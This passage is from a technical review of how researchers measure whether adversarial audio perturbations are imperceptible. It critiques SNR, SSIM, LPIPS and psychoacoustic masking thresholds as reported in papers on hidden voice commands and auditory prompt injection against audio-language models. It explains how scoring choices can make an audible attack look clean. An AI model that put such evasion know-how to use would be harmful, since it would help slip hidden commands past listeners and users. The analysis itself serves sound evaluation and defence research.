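| No noise, but the recording is 10% quieter | 20 dB | 46 dB | −20 dB |
| One sample changed by 0.5 | 27 dB | 53 dB | 0 dB |
| Echo at half strength | 6 dB | 32 dB | −6 dB |
| Short delay | −3 dB | 23 dB | Depends on the clip |

Doubling a clip's length with digital silence halves the MSE, because the same total error is spread over twice as many samples. This raises the PSNR by 3 dB without making the noise any quieter. The SNR doesn't change, because the silence adds no energy to either the clip or the perturbation.

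A recording that is 10% quieter gets the same SNR and PSNR as one with a steady hiss. Its volume drops by less than 1 dB, which few people would notice without a direct comparison, and it has no added noise. On the separate peak-based measure, the quieter recording scores 15 dB worse than the one with the hiss.

A single changed sample produces the opposite error. It would probably sound like a click, particularly in a pause, yet its SNR and PSNR are both about 7 dB better than those of the hiss, because changing one sample out of 48,000 adds little total energy. The peak-based measure easily detects this change, but it gives the same score to a perturbation that reaches its largest value once and to one that stays near that value throughout. It also depends on the single loudest sample of the clean clip. If someone bumped the microphone and produced a sample of 1, the score of the hiss would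 improve from −35 to −41 dB.

Delays and echoes lower the scores because all of these measures compare the two recordings sample by sample. A pure 1,000 Hz tone delayed by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, has an SNR of only 8.2 dB against the original, though nobody could hear that it started late. An echo at half strength has an SNR of 6 dB, well below the level at which a hiss would be quiet. Listeners might notice the echo if they compared the recordings, but without the original they could easily mistake it for the sound of the room.

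SI-SNR solves only the volume problem. The quieter recording becomes a perfect match, but the delayed tone still scores just 7.7 dB. Hussain and colleagues, who attacked models that take in sound and video, had a good reason to use SI-SNR. They rescaled each altered recording so that its largest sample was about 1, and ordinary SNR would have counted that rescaling as noise.

Their reading of the scores is harder to defend, because they count an SI-SNR above 0 dB as a sign of low distortion. By their own definition, the noise at 0 dB has as much energy as the signal. At 20 dB it has a hundredth as much. Three of their attacks scored between 0.05 and 0.56 dB and changed between 15% and 56% of the correct answers on the main test. The most effective attack changed 96%, with an SI-SNR of −6.2 dB, so its noise had about four times as much energy as the signal.

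Hussain and colleagues point out that the original sound may remain audible at negative values if the perturbation is structured rather than random. If so, people could probably still follow the original, but they would easily notice noise that strong. Hussain and colleagues also report that some of the attacks were close to the original by a learned image score computed on spectrograms, but they did not test this with listeners.

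### What counts as the clean clip

Every measure in this section needs a reference, and the choice of reference can leave most of the change out of the score. Suppose an attack adds the half-strength echo and the random noise to the example clip. The SNR is about 6 dB against the original recording, but about 21 dB against a copy that already has the echo, because then only the noise counts as a change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, scored their echo-like changes against an already reverberated version of the original and reported average SNRs of about 29 to 30 dB.

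An echoed reference is reasonable for testing whether a recording sounds like ordinary speech in a room, but a test of whether people could tell the recording from the clean clip has to use the clean clip as the reference.

Converting audio to a spectrogram and back can cause the same problem. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) altered spectrograms of music to fool a program that identifies genres, then rebuilt the sound from them. A spectrogram leaves out the phase of each frequency, which is the position of the wave in its cycle. For one kind of spectrogram, they had saved the original phase and rebuilt the music almost perfectly, with an SNR above 90 dB. For mel spectrograms, they had to estimate the phase, and the rebuilt music had an average SNR of only 8.7 dB even before any attack.

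They then measured the attacks against the rebuilt music:

| How the music was rebuilt | Rebuilding alone, against the original | Two attacks, against the rebuilt music |
|---|---|---|
| With the saved phase | Above 90 dB | 14.6 and 20.2 dB |
| From a mel spectrogram, with estimated phase | 8.7 dB | 42.7 and 44.2 dB |

The mel version was the noisier of the two, but it looks far cleaner in the last column because the reference already contained the damage from rebuilding. Against the original recording, its SNR would probably have stayed near 9 dB. Koerich and colleagues call the mel figures quite misleading and explain that the noise from rebuilding also masks the perturbation. Papers that work on spectrograms should therefore report the SNR of rebuilding alone, as Koerich and colleagues did, or compare the final audio with the original file.

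### Where the thresholds come from

Several papers treat an SNR of 20 dB as the point at which noise becomes inaudible. Koerich and colleagues credit this claim to Du and colleagues, who developed SirenAttack, and say that experiments on environmental sounds support it, referring readers to audio samples. But they also report that SirenAttack's examples averaged only 15.4 and 17.2 dB, which they consider so low that listeners would easily hear the perturbation.

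Xie and colleagues trace the same 20 dB limit to a different source, the distortion measure of Carlini and Wagner. But that measure compares peaks, and their 2018 paper sets no limit on SNR. The closest figure in it is a measured mean of −20 dB for perturbations hidden in classical music. The attribution is especially odd because Xie and colleagues chose SNR on the grounds that the ear responds to energy rather than to the size of individual samples. They did not run a listening test.

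The existing listening evidence gives little support to the 20 dB threshold. Koerich and colleagues played pairs of original and altered music to four people through a desktop computer's speakers. On average, the listeners heard a difference in every pair, and most of them described a small background noise. This is only a weak test of the threshold, because there were so few listeners and many of the clips were probably below 20 dB.

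Fang and colleagues ran a larger study with 38 people, who each heard ten songs containing hidden commands. Listeners called these clips normal 13% of the time through a loudspeaker and 6% of the time through headphones, compared with about 92% for unaltered songs in both conditions. The attack's SNR averaged 21.9 dB against online recognisers but only 15.8 dB against voice assistants when played through the air, and the paper does not give the SNR of the clips used in the listening study. The study is strong evidence against the threshold if those clips were close to 21.9 dB, but if they were close to 15.8 dB, it mainly confirms that noise at that level is audible.

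The same study suggests that SNR does not fully capture how easily people recognise a hidden command. Two older attacks in the study had average SNRs of 12.5 and 12.7 dB, but listeners who heard each clip once through the loudspeaker recognised 29% of the hidden commands from the first attack and 57% from the second. The clips in the listening test may have differed from the averages, but a gap of 0.2 dB is unlikely to explain a recognition rate about twice as high. A perturbation that sounds like speech is probably much easier to notice than a hiss with the same energy.

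Keeping the added noise 20 dB below the speech may also not be enough. If the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 dB below a person talking, as Carlini and Wagner suggest, the added noise is about 11 dB louder than that background, and listeners could plausibly hear it in any pause.

Another convention treats −32 dB on the peak-based scale as the limit of what people can hear. That figure does not appear in the paper by Carlini and Wagner, where the nearest is a mean of −31 dB. If the convention grew out of that result, it treats the distortion one attack needed as a limit of human hearing. Neither the −32 dB figure nor any of the paper's figures came from a listening test. The paper also reports a mean of −38 dB with an improved method, and −18 dB when the examples carried as much hidden text as the recogniser could output. Making the examples survive MP3 compression added about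 15 dB to the perturbation.

The comparison with a quiet room does not show that a perturbation is inaudible. Carlini and Wagner took it from a signal processing textbook, and it concerns overall sound levels, while their measure uses only the largest sample of each signal. People can also hear the background noise of a quiet room if they pay attention, so a perturbation at that level may be audible.

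The convention that a PSNR of 40 dB is excellent comes from images. In an 8-bit picture, 40 dB corresponds to an RMS error of 2.55 brightness levels, or 1% of the range. The threshold seems to be a rule of thumb rather than the result of a particular experiment, and any support for it comes from people looking at pictures. Martini warns that even for images, PSNR is not always a good guide to the quality people see. For the example clip, a PSNR of 40 dB means an SNR of 20, 14 or 8 dB, depending on whether the peak is 0.5, 1 or 2. At 8 dB, the noise has about 40% of the amplitude of the speech, and almost everyone would hear it.

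## SSIM: from pictures to waveforms and spectrograms

SNR and PSNR average a perturbation's energy over the whole clip, so the score can stay high despite a hiss in a pause if the clip also has a long stretch of loud speech. The structural similarity index (SSIM) may avoid this problem because it compares two signals one small patch at a time and averages the results, but its inventors chose its settings for photographs. Anyone using it on sound must reuse or replace those settings, and that choice can move the score of the same audio from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

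### Luminance, contrast and structure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) to predict how people would rate a damaged picture. They assumed that people look at a picture mainly to make out the structure of the objects in it. A change in lighting leaves that structure intact, so it should lower the score less than a blur that destroys detail.

A program first places a small window over the same part of both pictures. In the 2004 version, the window is 11 by 11 pixels, and pixels near its centre count for more. For the clean patch x and the altered patch y, it computes the means μx and μy, the standard deviations σx and σy, and the covariance σxy, which is positive if the two patches get brighter and darker in the same places. Wang, Bovik and Sheikh (2005), in *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment*, give the three comparisons as follows.

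Luminance: l = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

Contrast: c = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

Structure: s = (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

The local score is the product of the three. Setting C3 to half of C2 makes the formula shorter.

SSIM = (2μxμy + C1)(2σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1)(σx² + σy² + C2))

The window then moves along by one pixel, and the final score is the average over all positions. Identical pictures score 1. Unrelated patches score near 0, and a patch with its light and dark areas swapped can score below 0.

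The constants C1 and C2 prevent division by a number close to zero where a patch is almost black or almost flat. They equal (K1·L)² and (K2·L)², where L is the range of possible pixel values. With K1 = 0.01, K2 = 0.03 and the usual range of 255, C1 is 6.5 and C2 is 58.5. Wang and colleagues call their values of K1 and K2 "somewhat arbitrary", but found that other values made little difference on their pictures.

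SSIM's designers tested it on 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, which volunteers had rated for quality, and it predicted the ratings better than PSNR did. They also made several damaged versions of a picture of a boat, all with the same mean squared error (MSE). The version with a uniform shift in brightness had an SSIM of 0.99, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions had about 0.7. These scores match how the pictures look, whereas PSNR would have been the same for all of them.

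### A close relative of mean squared error

SSIM is less different from MSE than its three terms suggest. If the two patches have the same mean, the luminance term is 1 and the rest of the formula simplifies to

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σx² + σy² + C2),

where the MSE is that of the patch alone. In this case SSIM is the local squared error divided by how much the two patches vary, so an error costs less in a busy patch than in a flat one.

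Dosselmann and Yang (2009), in *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*, derived a more general link between SSIM and MSE, leaving out the constants. They also made five sets of ten damaged versions of each of 15 standard test pictures, using noise, blur, compression and other faults, and ranked the versions within each set by both measures. Across the 75 sets, the average rank correlation was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.64. MSE reacted more strongly to noise and SSIM to blur.

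Part of that agreement comes from the design of the test. The damage ranged from barely visible to severe, and almost any sensible measure would score a ruined picture below a nearly perfect one. SSIM does match people's ratings somewhat better than PSNR. Dosselmann and Yang cite an earlier study by SSIM's own developers in which it correlated 0.94 with those ratings, against 0.87 for PSNR. They consider that gap surprisingly small given SSIM's reputation.

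A program can still change SSIM greatly without changing MSE. Wang and colleagues started from a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.30 and, by adjusting it while holding its MSE fixed, could raise SSIM to 0.93 or lower it to −0.54. The high-scoring picture kept the structure of the original, so the higher SSIM reflected something people would value in a photograph. An attacker's program could run the same kind of search on audio, where there is much less reason to expect that a higher SSIM means a less audible change.

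### On a waveform, the constant sets the result

Wang and colleagues suggested that SSIM could compare any two signals. For a waveform, a program can slide a one-dimensional window along the samples instead of a square window over a picture. The formula assumes values of zero or more, but audio samples can be positive or negative, and they average almost zero over a window of reasonable length. There is then no brightness to compare, so the luminance term is 1 and the short formula above applies.

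In the pause of the example clip, the background has an RMS of 0.001 and the added noise an RMS of 0.005. The variances are therefore 0.000001 for the clean pause and 0.000026 for the noisy one, and the covariance is 0.000001 because the noise is unrelated to the background. Audio samples run from −1 to 1, so by the usual convention L is 2 and C2 is 0.0036.

SSIM = (0.000002 + 0.0036) / (0.000027 + 0.0036) ≈ 0.99

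With C2 close to zero, the same pause scores 0.000002 / 0.000027, or about 0.07. The audio is identical in both cases, with noise at five times the amplitude of the background. The larger C2 determines the earlier score because it is more than 100 times as large as everything else in the formula.

The table extends the calculation to other changes, for a clip in which pauses take up a fifth of the time and the rest is speech of constant loudness.

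| Change | L = 2 (C2 = 0.0036) | L = 1 (C2 = 0.0009) | C2 near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, pause only | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Noise, average over the whole clip | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.81 |
| Whole clip 10% quieter, no noise | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Whisper with an RMS of 0.005, replaced by silence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Whole clip replaced by silence | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |

With the usual recipe, deleting an entire whispered recording lowers SSIM by less than 0.01. The recipe also removes SSIM's main advantage over SNR. A hiss and a slight drop in volume, each with an SNR of 20 dB, both get an SSIM of 0.997. The hiss scores clearly worse only when C2 is small, because only then does the damage to the pause affect the score.

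Photographs rarely cause this problem. The test picture Baboon has a variance of about 2,300, so C2 is only about 1% of the sum of the two variances. For the whole example clip, C2 is 72% of that sum because speech has a low RMS, which also gives it a high PSNR.

Removing C2 doesn't solve the problem either, because the score then depends only on the ratio between noise and background. If both were a thousand times weaker, the pause would still score 0.07, although both would be inaudible at normal volume. Wang and colleagues had tried a version without constants, and it predicted people's ratings poorly, which they blamed on unstable results in nearly flat areas. Audio has many such areas, and in digital silence the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

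A wrong value of L distorts the score even more. If a program keeps the image setting of 255 for samples between −1 and 1, C2 is 58.5, and replacing the whole clip with silence still scores above 0.9999. If the samples are 16-bit integers, the same mistake makes C2 negligible, and the noisy pause scores about 0.08. A paper that reports SSIM on waveforms must therefore state the sample scale, L and both constants for readers to be able to interpret the score.

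SSIM also shares SNR's weakness to small shifts in time. With C2 near zero, a steady 1,000 Hz tone that starts half a millisecond late scores −1 against the original, because every peak now lines up with a trough. Flipping the sign of every sample makes no audible difference to an ordinary recording, but it gives a score of −1 in any window where the samples average zero. In a very short window with a mean well away from zero, the luminance and structure terms are both −1, so their product is a perfect 1. This can easily happen with an 11-sample window at 16,000 samples per second, which lasts only 0.7 milliseconds, much less than one cycle of a typical voice.

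In *AudioVMAF*, Biswas and Mundt (2023) compared a waveform version of SSIM with listeners' ratings from earlier MUSHRA tests. The listeners had rated 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixtures of the two, compressed at various bit rates. In the mono test, SSIM had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ratings, while ViSQOL, a dedicated audio measure, reached 0.81.

SSIM failed mostly on the tests' anchors, which were deliberately degraded by removing all sound above 3.5 or 7 kHz. Listeners notice at once that such a recording is dull, but the anchors scored almost as high as the original on SSIM and similar measures. This is probably because high frequencies carry little of the energy in most speech and music, so removing them causes only a small squared error. Without the anchors, the correlation rose to 0.70. SSIM on waveforms can therefore rank some kinds of compression damage fairly well,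 but its score for a mainly high-frequency perturbation might be much too high.

### Turning the sound into a picture

Researchers can instead compute SSIM on spectrograms, which at least show the frequencies a change affects. This requires several choices unrelated to how the clip sounds.

Suppose the background in the pause is 60 dB below the loudest point of the spectrogram, and the added noise raises it by 14 dB, as in the example. The program scales each picture's values to run from 0 to 1, and L is 1. The next table gives only the luminance term for that pause, treating both patches as flat.

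| How the program draws the spectrogram | Luminance term |
|---|---|
| Energy on a linear scale | 1.00 |
| Decibels, floor 40 dB below the loudest point | 1.00 |
| Decibels, floor 60 dB below | 0.002 |
| Decibels, floor 80 dB below | 0.87 |
| Same as the previous row, but with dark meaning loud | 0.97 |
| Decibels, floor 100 dB below | 0.96 |

On a linear scale, the background and the noise are both so much quieter than the loudest vowel that they appear almost black. A decibel scale makes the quiet parts visible, but the score then depends on the floor, the level below which the program treats everything as silence. A floor at 40 dB hides both the background and the noise. A floor at 60 dB makes the clean pause exactly zero, and SSIM treats almost any other value as completely different from zero. Lower floors make the pause a lighter grey, so the same change affects the score less. Even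 swapping black and white changes the score, because the luminance term measures a change relative to the brightness around it.

Normalising each picture by its own loudest point removes the effect of a change in overall volume, which is often desirable. But a single loud click in the altered clip becomes the new maximum and darkens the rest of its picture, so SSIM drops even where the sound hasn't changed. Using the clean clip's maximum for both pictures avoids this, but the altered picture may then contain values above 1, which need handling.

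Colour can matter too. Biswas and Mundt turned spectrograms into short colour videos and scored them with VMAF, a widely used program for rating video quality. With their best settings, the correlation with listeners in the mono test was 0.87. It fell to 0.73 when grey replaced the colours, and to 0.42 when the spectrogram was drawn once instead of filling the frame with copies, although the copies contain no extra information about the sound. VMAF is more complicated than SSIM, but the result shows how much an image measure can depend on the way a spectrogram is drawn.

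Because a spectrogram leaves out phase, short delays barely change the picture. But many waveforms can share one spectrogram, so a perfect match does not prove that two recordings sound the same. A mel spectrogram discards more detail because it adds up the energy within each band. Two sounds that differ only inside a band, such as a whistle and a narrow hiss of the same strength, can look nearly alike.

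### Why up-down is not left-right

A cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves up or to the left. In a spectrogram, moving a pattern to the right makes the sound happen later, but moving it up changes its pitch and can turn one vowel into another. SSIM's round window, however, treats time and frequency alike. A single voice in a spectrogram also appears as separate stripes at multiples of its pitch, whereas the parts of an object in a photograph usually touch.

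The time and frequency range the window covers depends on the spectrogram. With a step of 10 milliseconds and 80 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, an 11-by-11 window covers 110 milliseconds and about 290 Hz at the bottom of the picture, or about 2,500 Hz at the top. A 110-millisecond window can contain a whole consonant and part of the next vowel, so SSIM averages a short burst of noise with the sound around it.

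Namgyal, Hepburn and colleagues (2023), in *What You Hear Is What You See*, found a sign of the difference between time and frequency when they adapted another image measure to sound. The measure uses small filters that predict each point of an image from its neighbours. After training on spectrograms, the filters for fine detail relied almost entirely on the moments just before and after, in the same frequency band. Those for coarse detail relied on other bands at the same moment. By contrast, filters trained on photographs used neighbours in both directions for fine detail. However, a third set, trained to match people's ratings of audio, also used both directions, so it isn't clear that a good measure of sound must treat time and frequency separately.

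### The case for comparing pictures of sound

A version of SSIM could still work on sound, and researchers have been developing the idea for nearly two decades. Kandadai, Hardin and Creusere applied SSIM to audio quality in 2008. In *Evaluating Sensorineural Hearing Loss with an Auditory Nerve Model*, Hines and Harte (2010) credit them with showing that it has potential for comparing and tuning audio compression.

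Hines and Harte replaced the spectrogram with a neurogram, a picture of simulated activity in the auditory nerve, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. They played 192 recorded sentences to a computer model of the ear, once with normal hearing and once with each of five degrees of hearing loss. For each speech sound, they used SSIM to compare the neurogram from each degree of loss with the normal one. The score generally fell as the loss got worse. For neurograms that preserve the precise timing of nerve impulses, SSIM separated the degrees of loss better than simple error measures.

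The results were weaker for neurograms that average over time. For one loud vowel that Hines and Harte show, the score was 0.43 for mild loss, 0.39 for moderate loss and 0.43 for profound loss, while a simple error measure ranked the three correctly. They also tried different window sizes, found that longer windows made the degrees of loss harder to tell apart in the averaged neurograms, and settled on windows of 3 to 5 pixels instead of the 11 used for photographs.

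This work led to the neurogram similarity index measure (NSIM). *Using Neurogram Similarity Index Measure (NSIM) to Model Hearing Loss* (Cheema and Puria, 2025) gives its formula, which keeps SSIM's luminance and structure terms and drops contrast, because contrast had made almost no difference.

NSIM = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1) · (σxy + C3) / (σxσy + C3)

The window is 3 by 3 pixels. Cheema and Puria write C1 as 0.01·L, whereas the original definition of SSIM squares this product. That may be a misprint, but it is another reason to check the constants before comparing scores across papers.

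Cheema and Puria also found that a lower NSIM doesn't necessarily mean listeners understand less speech. They simulated the hearing of 94 people who had taken a consonant-recognition test. NSIM began to fall with the slightest hearing loss, but people's scores began to fall only beyond a loss of about 25 dB. The researchers got useful predictions only after training a separate model to convert NSIM and other measurements into test scores.

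ViSQOL, which did well in the comparison by Biswas and Mundt, takes the same approach to sound quality. As Chinen, Lim and colleagues (2020) describe in *ViSQOL v3*, the program makes spectrograms with frequency bands modelled on the ear, cuts them into patches of about half a second and aligns each altered patch with its clean counterpart. It then computes NSIM in each band, and a model trained on listening tests converts the results into a predicted opinion score. The alignment removes the problem with delays, and the training ties the final score to listeners' ratings, which raw SSIM does not do.

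Chinen and colleagues found a related problem with pauses in ViSQOL. Earlier versions gave a very low score when the clean clip was almost silent and the other had extremely faint noise, although listeners would have heard no difference. The measure used a logarithmic scale, which made tiny differences look large. They added a fixed floor and a second floor that rises during loud moments. This is a sensible repair, since the right floor depends on what people can hear, but faint noise in a pause now gets a good or bad score depending on whether it is below or above that floor. They advise careful checks before using ViSQOL on a new kind of sound, which includes adversarial perturbations because the training data came from audio compression.

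Namgyal and colleagues tested image measures on spectrograms. They used 195 four-second music clips and four damaged versions of each, made with added noise, distortion, a limiter (which holds down the loudest parts) and a filter that removes high frequencies. At least five people on Mechanical Turk had rated each clip from 1 to 5 without hearing the original. The mel spectrograms had 512 bands, a window of 2,048 samples and a step of 64, at about 16,000 samples per second. The table gives the absolute value of each measure's rank correlation with the ratings, because some measures rise with quality and others fall.

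| Measure | Distortion | Added noise | All damage together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM on spectrograms | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MSE on spectrograms | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ViSQOL | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

The best evidence for using SSIM on spectrograms is its result across all types of damage combined. SSIM was clearly better than MSE at comparing one kind of damage with another. But for added noise alone, the category closest to most adversarial perturbations, MSE did just as well. The results for the limiter and the filter were weak for every measure, and Namgyal and colleagues think they could be due to chance. In some pairs, people rated the damaged clip above the original.

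ViSQOL scored 0.23 here but 0.81 in the tests used by Biswas and Mundt, so a measure's success depends greatly on the type of damage. Both studies were about how bad audible faults sound. A measure can rank obvious faults correctly and still be useless for deciding whether a very faint one is audible, which is what matters for an imperceptible attack. The clips in the 2023 study were also music, which tends to have fewer silent gaps than speech.

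### Image scores on adversarial audio

Hussain and colleagues used LPIPS, a learned metric related to SSIM. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the original and attacked spectrograms, so a lower score means they are more alike. The network was trained on photographs. LPIPS was 0.08 for the attack on the part of the model that encodes sound, which Hussain and colleagues count as low perceptual distortion. The same audio had a scale-invariant SNR of −1.77 dB, so the noise had about 1.5 times the energy of the original sound. The attack changed 89% of the model's correct answers on the main test.

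Set side by side, their results show how little LPIPS moves.

| Scale-invariant SNR | Noise energy relative to the original sound | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.56 dB (three attacks) | 0.9 to 1.0 times | 0.06 |
| −1.02 dB | 1.3 times | 0.07 |
| −1.77 dB | 1.5 times | 0.08 |
| −6.23 dB | 4.2 times | 0.14 |
| −11.48 dB | 14 times | 0.22 |

LPIPS ranks the attacks in the same order as SNR, apart from ties, so it adds almost nothing to the ranking here. Its scores can also look misleadingly small, since noise with 14 times the energy of the original scores only 0.22. Without listening tests, there is no basis for calling a score of 0.08 low.

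The case for comparing spectrograms is stronger when an attack regenerates the audio. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter an internal description of the speech and then rebuild the sound with a vocoder, a program that generates audio from such descriptions. The rebuilt waveform can differ from the original at every sample even where it sounds the same, so SNR would be misleading. They report a correlation of 0.9733 between the clean and altered mel spectrograms of one representative clip.

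Most of that high figure may come from features that any intelligible copy of a sentence would share, such as the pattern of words and pauses and the greater energy at low frequencies. A correlation of 0.9733 leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained. If the spectrogram values have a standard deviation of 15 dB, which is plausible for speech, the typical mismatch at each point is about 3.4 dB. Listeners might miss a mismatch of that size in some places and notice it in others. Correlation also does not change when every value in the spectrogram rises by the same amount.

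Liao and colleagues acknowledge that automatic measures alone can't show whether a change is imperceptible, and they also asked ten volunteers to compare clean and altered clips. The volunteers judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. This is much stronger evidence than one correlation, although the paper doesn't report how often listeners hear a difference between identical clips.

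## Auditory masking and quality scores built on hearing

SNR, PSNR and SSIM use no information about human hearing. Whether people hear a perturbation depends on its frequency, the other sounds present and the playback volume. Researchers measured these effects long before attacks on speech recognisers existed, and engineers used the results to leave inaudible detail out of compressed audio files. Masking thresholds and some quality scores build on that work. A masking threshold estimates how strong an added sound can be at each frequency before people notice it, while these quality scores predict how listeners would rate the whole recording.

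### Why equal energy is not equally audible

In a silent room, a person hears a tone only if it is above a certain level, called the threshold in quiet. The appendix to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* approximates this threshold in decibels as a function of the frequency f in kilohertz.

A(f) = 3.64·f^(−0.8) − 6.5·e^(−0.6·(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001·f⁴

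The hearing threshold in quiet is about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 51 dB at 15,000 Hz. A 10 dB tone would therefore be inaudible at 100 Hz but audible at 3,300 Hz, even though its energy is the same.

A louder sound raises the hearing threshold for other sounds near it in frequency. The inner ear separates sound into frequency ranges called critical bands, and a sound hides others most effectively within its own band. The Bark scale measures frequency in these bands, with 24 of them between 20 and 16,000 Hz.

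z(f) = 13·arctan(0.76·f) + 3.5·arctan((f/7.5)²)

By this formula, one Bark is about 160 Hz wide around 1,000 Hz and about 700 Hz wide around 4,000 Hz.

Masking also works over time. As Eisenhofer and colleagues explain in *Dompteur*, the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and during that time a fainter sound at the same frequency can go unheard. A loud sound can also hide one that comes just before it, though the effect is much weaker.

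A steady hiss is therefore easiest to hear in the pauses. If the example clip from the earlier sections is played with the speech at 65 dB, roughly the level of conversation, the added noise is at 45 dB overall and about 33 dB in the critical band around 3,300 Hz. A loud vowel could mask the noise in that band. In a pause, the noise is 14 dB above the recording's own background and nearly 40 dB above the threshold in quiet. Masking from the last word may cover the first moments of the pause, but not the rest of a long one.

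### Computing a masking threshold

Qin and colleagues cut the clean clip into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and compute the spectrum of each. They then shift the spectrum so its loudest point is at 96 dB, an assumed playback level.

Next, the program finds maskers, the sounds strong enough to hide others. A masker must be a peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in quiet and be the strongest point within half a Bark. The program adds the energy of the two neighbouring points to each peak. Noise hides other sounds better than a pure tone does, but Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which gives a lower, more cautious threshold.

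Each masker then gets its own threshold, which falls off with distance. For a masker of level L at z Bark, the threshold at z′ Bark is

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275·z + S

where S depends on the direction:

- below the masker, S = 27·(z′ − z), which is negative
- above the masker, S = (−27 + 0.37·max(L − 40, 0))·(z′ − z)

The slope below the masker is always 27 dB per Bark, but the slope above it gets gentler as the masker gets louder. Loud sounds therefore mask frequencies above their own much more than frequencies below.

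Finally, the program adds the thresholds of all the maskers to the threshold in quiet, as powers rather than decibels.

θ = 10·log₁₀(10^(A/10) + Σ 10^(T/10))

According to the model, people cannot hear a perturbation that stays below θ at every frequency in every window.

Suppose the clean sound is a 1,000 Hz tone at 80 dB, and someone adds either a 60 dB tone at 1,100 Hz or a 10 dB tone at 4,000 Hz. The clean tone is the masker. It is at 8.5 Bark, so the fixed terms take 8.4 dB off its level, and the slope on its higher-frequency side is −27 + 0.37·40 = −12.2 dB per Bark.

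| | Added tone at 1,100 Hz | Added tone at 4,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the masker | 0.62 Bark | 8.75 Bark |
| Threshold from the masker | 64 dB | −35 dB |
| Threshold in quiet | 3 dB | −3 dB |
| Combined threshold | 64 dB | −3 dB |
| Level of the added tone | 60 dB | 10 dB |
| Prediction | Inaudible | Audible |
| SNR | 20 dB | 70 dB |

The tone that people should not hear has 100,000 times the power of the one they should, so SNR and PSNR both wrongly score it 50 dB worse. Listeners might still hear the tone at 1,100 Hz, because two steady tones so close in frequency can beat against each other and sound rough, which the formula doesn't account for.

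### Why noise below the threshold may still be heard

In the 2019 listening study, people who compared masked examples with the clean clips still picked out the clean one 66% of the time, perhaps partly because the threshold was not a strict limit. Qin and colleagues penalise the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold and balance that penalty against fooling the recogniser, so a finished example can exceed the threshold in places.

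The comparison also checks each point of the spectrum separately, while the ear adds up energy within a critical band. Around 1,000 Hz, about 20 points of the spectrum fall within one Bark. Noise that sits just below the threshold at all of them has about 13 dB more energy in that band than a single tone at the threshold, and people could plausibly hear it.

The formulas describe an average listener. Some people hear better than average, particularly young people at high frequencies, so they may hear noise just below the average threshold.

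Playback volume matters even more, and turning the sound down can make a perturbation easier to hear. Suppose the loudest component of the clean clip is at 1,000 Hz and the perturbation has a component at 1,600 Hz that is 40 dB weaker. If the loudest component plays at the assumed 96 dB, the masking threshold at 1,600 Hz is 68 dB and the perturbation, at 56 dB, is inaudible. If the listener lowers the volume by 30 dB, the perturbation drops to 26 dB but becomes audible, because a quieter masker hides much less at higher frequencies and the threshold drops to between 5 and 6 dB.

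The same error can affect pauses. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) first bring every short frame of the clip to roughly the same level, which they describe as an approximation. This treats the faint background in a pause as if it were as loud as a vowel, so it overestimates how much noise the background can hide at higher frequencies.

These models come from audio compression. Eisenhofer and colleagues take their thresholds from MPEG-1, an early standard for compressed audio and video, and Szurley and Kolter use a closely related model. Engineers could check by ear that the thresholds hid the rounding errors from compression. That check is weak evidence that the thresholds also hide adversarial perturbations, because an attacker's search can exploit any error in the formula.

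The thresholds are also imprecise in time. At 16,000 samples per second, the windows used by Qin and colleagues last 128 milliseconds. A loud vowel that starts late in a window raises the threshold for the whole window, which can let through noise just before the vowel, where masking is weak. Many attacks also leave out masking over time. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which alters recordings to protect voices from cloning, uses only frequency masking.

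Despite these faults, the thresholds do reflect what people can hear to some extent. Eisenhofer and colleagues used them as a defence, removing whatever the masking model marks as inaudible from a speech recogniser's input. Attackers who knew about the filter could still fool the recogniser, but they had to add far more noise. A test with 355 people confirmed that these examples were much easier to notice. With very aggressive filtering, the researchers found no working attack, but the recogniser also got worse at ordinary speech.

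### What the quality scores measure

A masking threshold gives a separate limit for every frequency and window. Researchers usually want a single number, and several scores from telephony and speech synthesis provide one. The table lists what each was built or tested on.

| Score | Input | Scale | Built or tested on | Adversarial noise included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Clean clip and altered recording | −0.5 to 4.5 before conversion to an opinion score | Telephone networks and speech compression | No |
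| POLQA | Clean clip and altered recording | Opinion score, up to 4.5 (narrowband) or 4.8 (fullband) | Newer telephone systems, in 11 languages and dialects | No |
| STOI | Clean clip and altered recording | About 0 to 1 | Noisy speech after processing | No |
| NISQA | Altered recording only | 1 to 5 | Compression, background noise, lost packets, clipping and live calls | No |
| UTMOS | Altered recording only | 1 to 5 | Synthetic speech | No |
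| Zimtohrli | Clean clip and altered recording | Similarity score, tuned for ranking | Compressed and damaged speech and music | No |

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) aligns the two recordings in time, models what the ear receives from each, and turns the difference into a score. The original 2001 version imitates a telephone handset, which strongly weakens frequencies below 300 Hz and above 3,100 Hz. A later wideband version covers 50 to 7,000 Hz.

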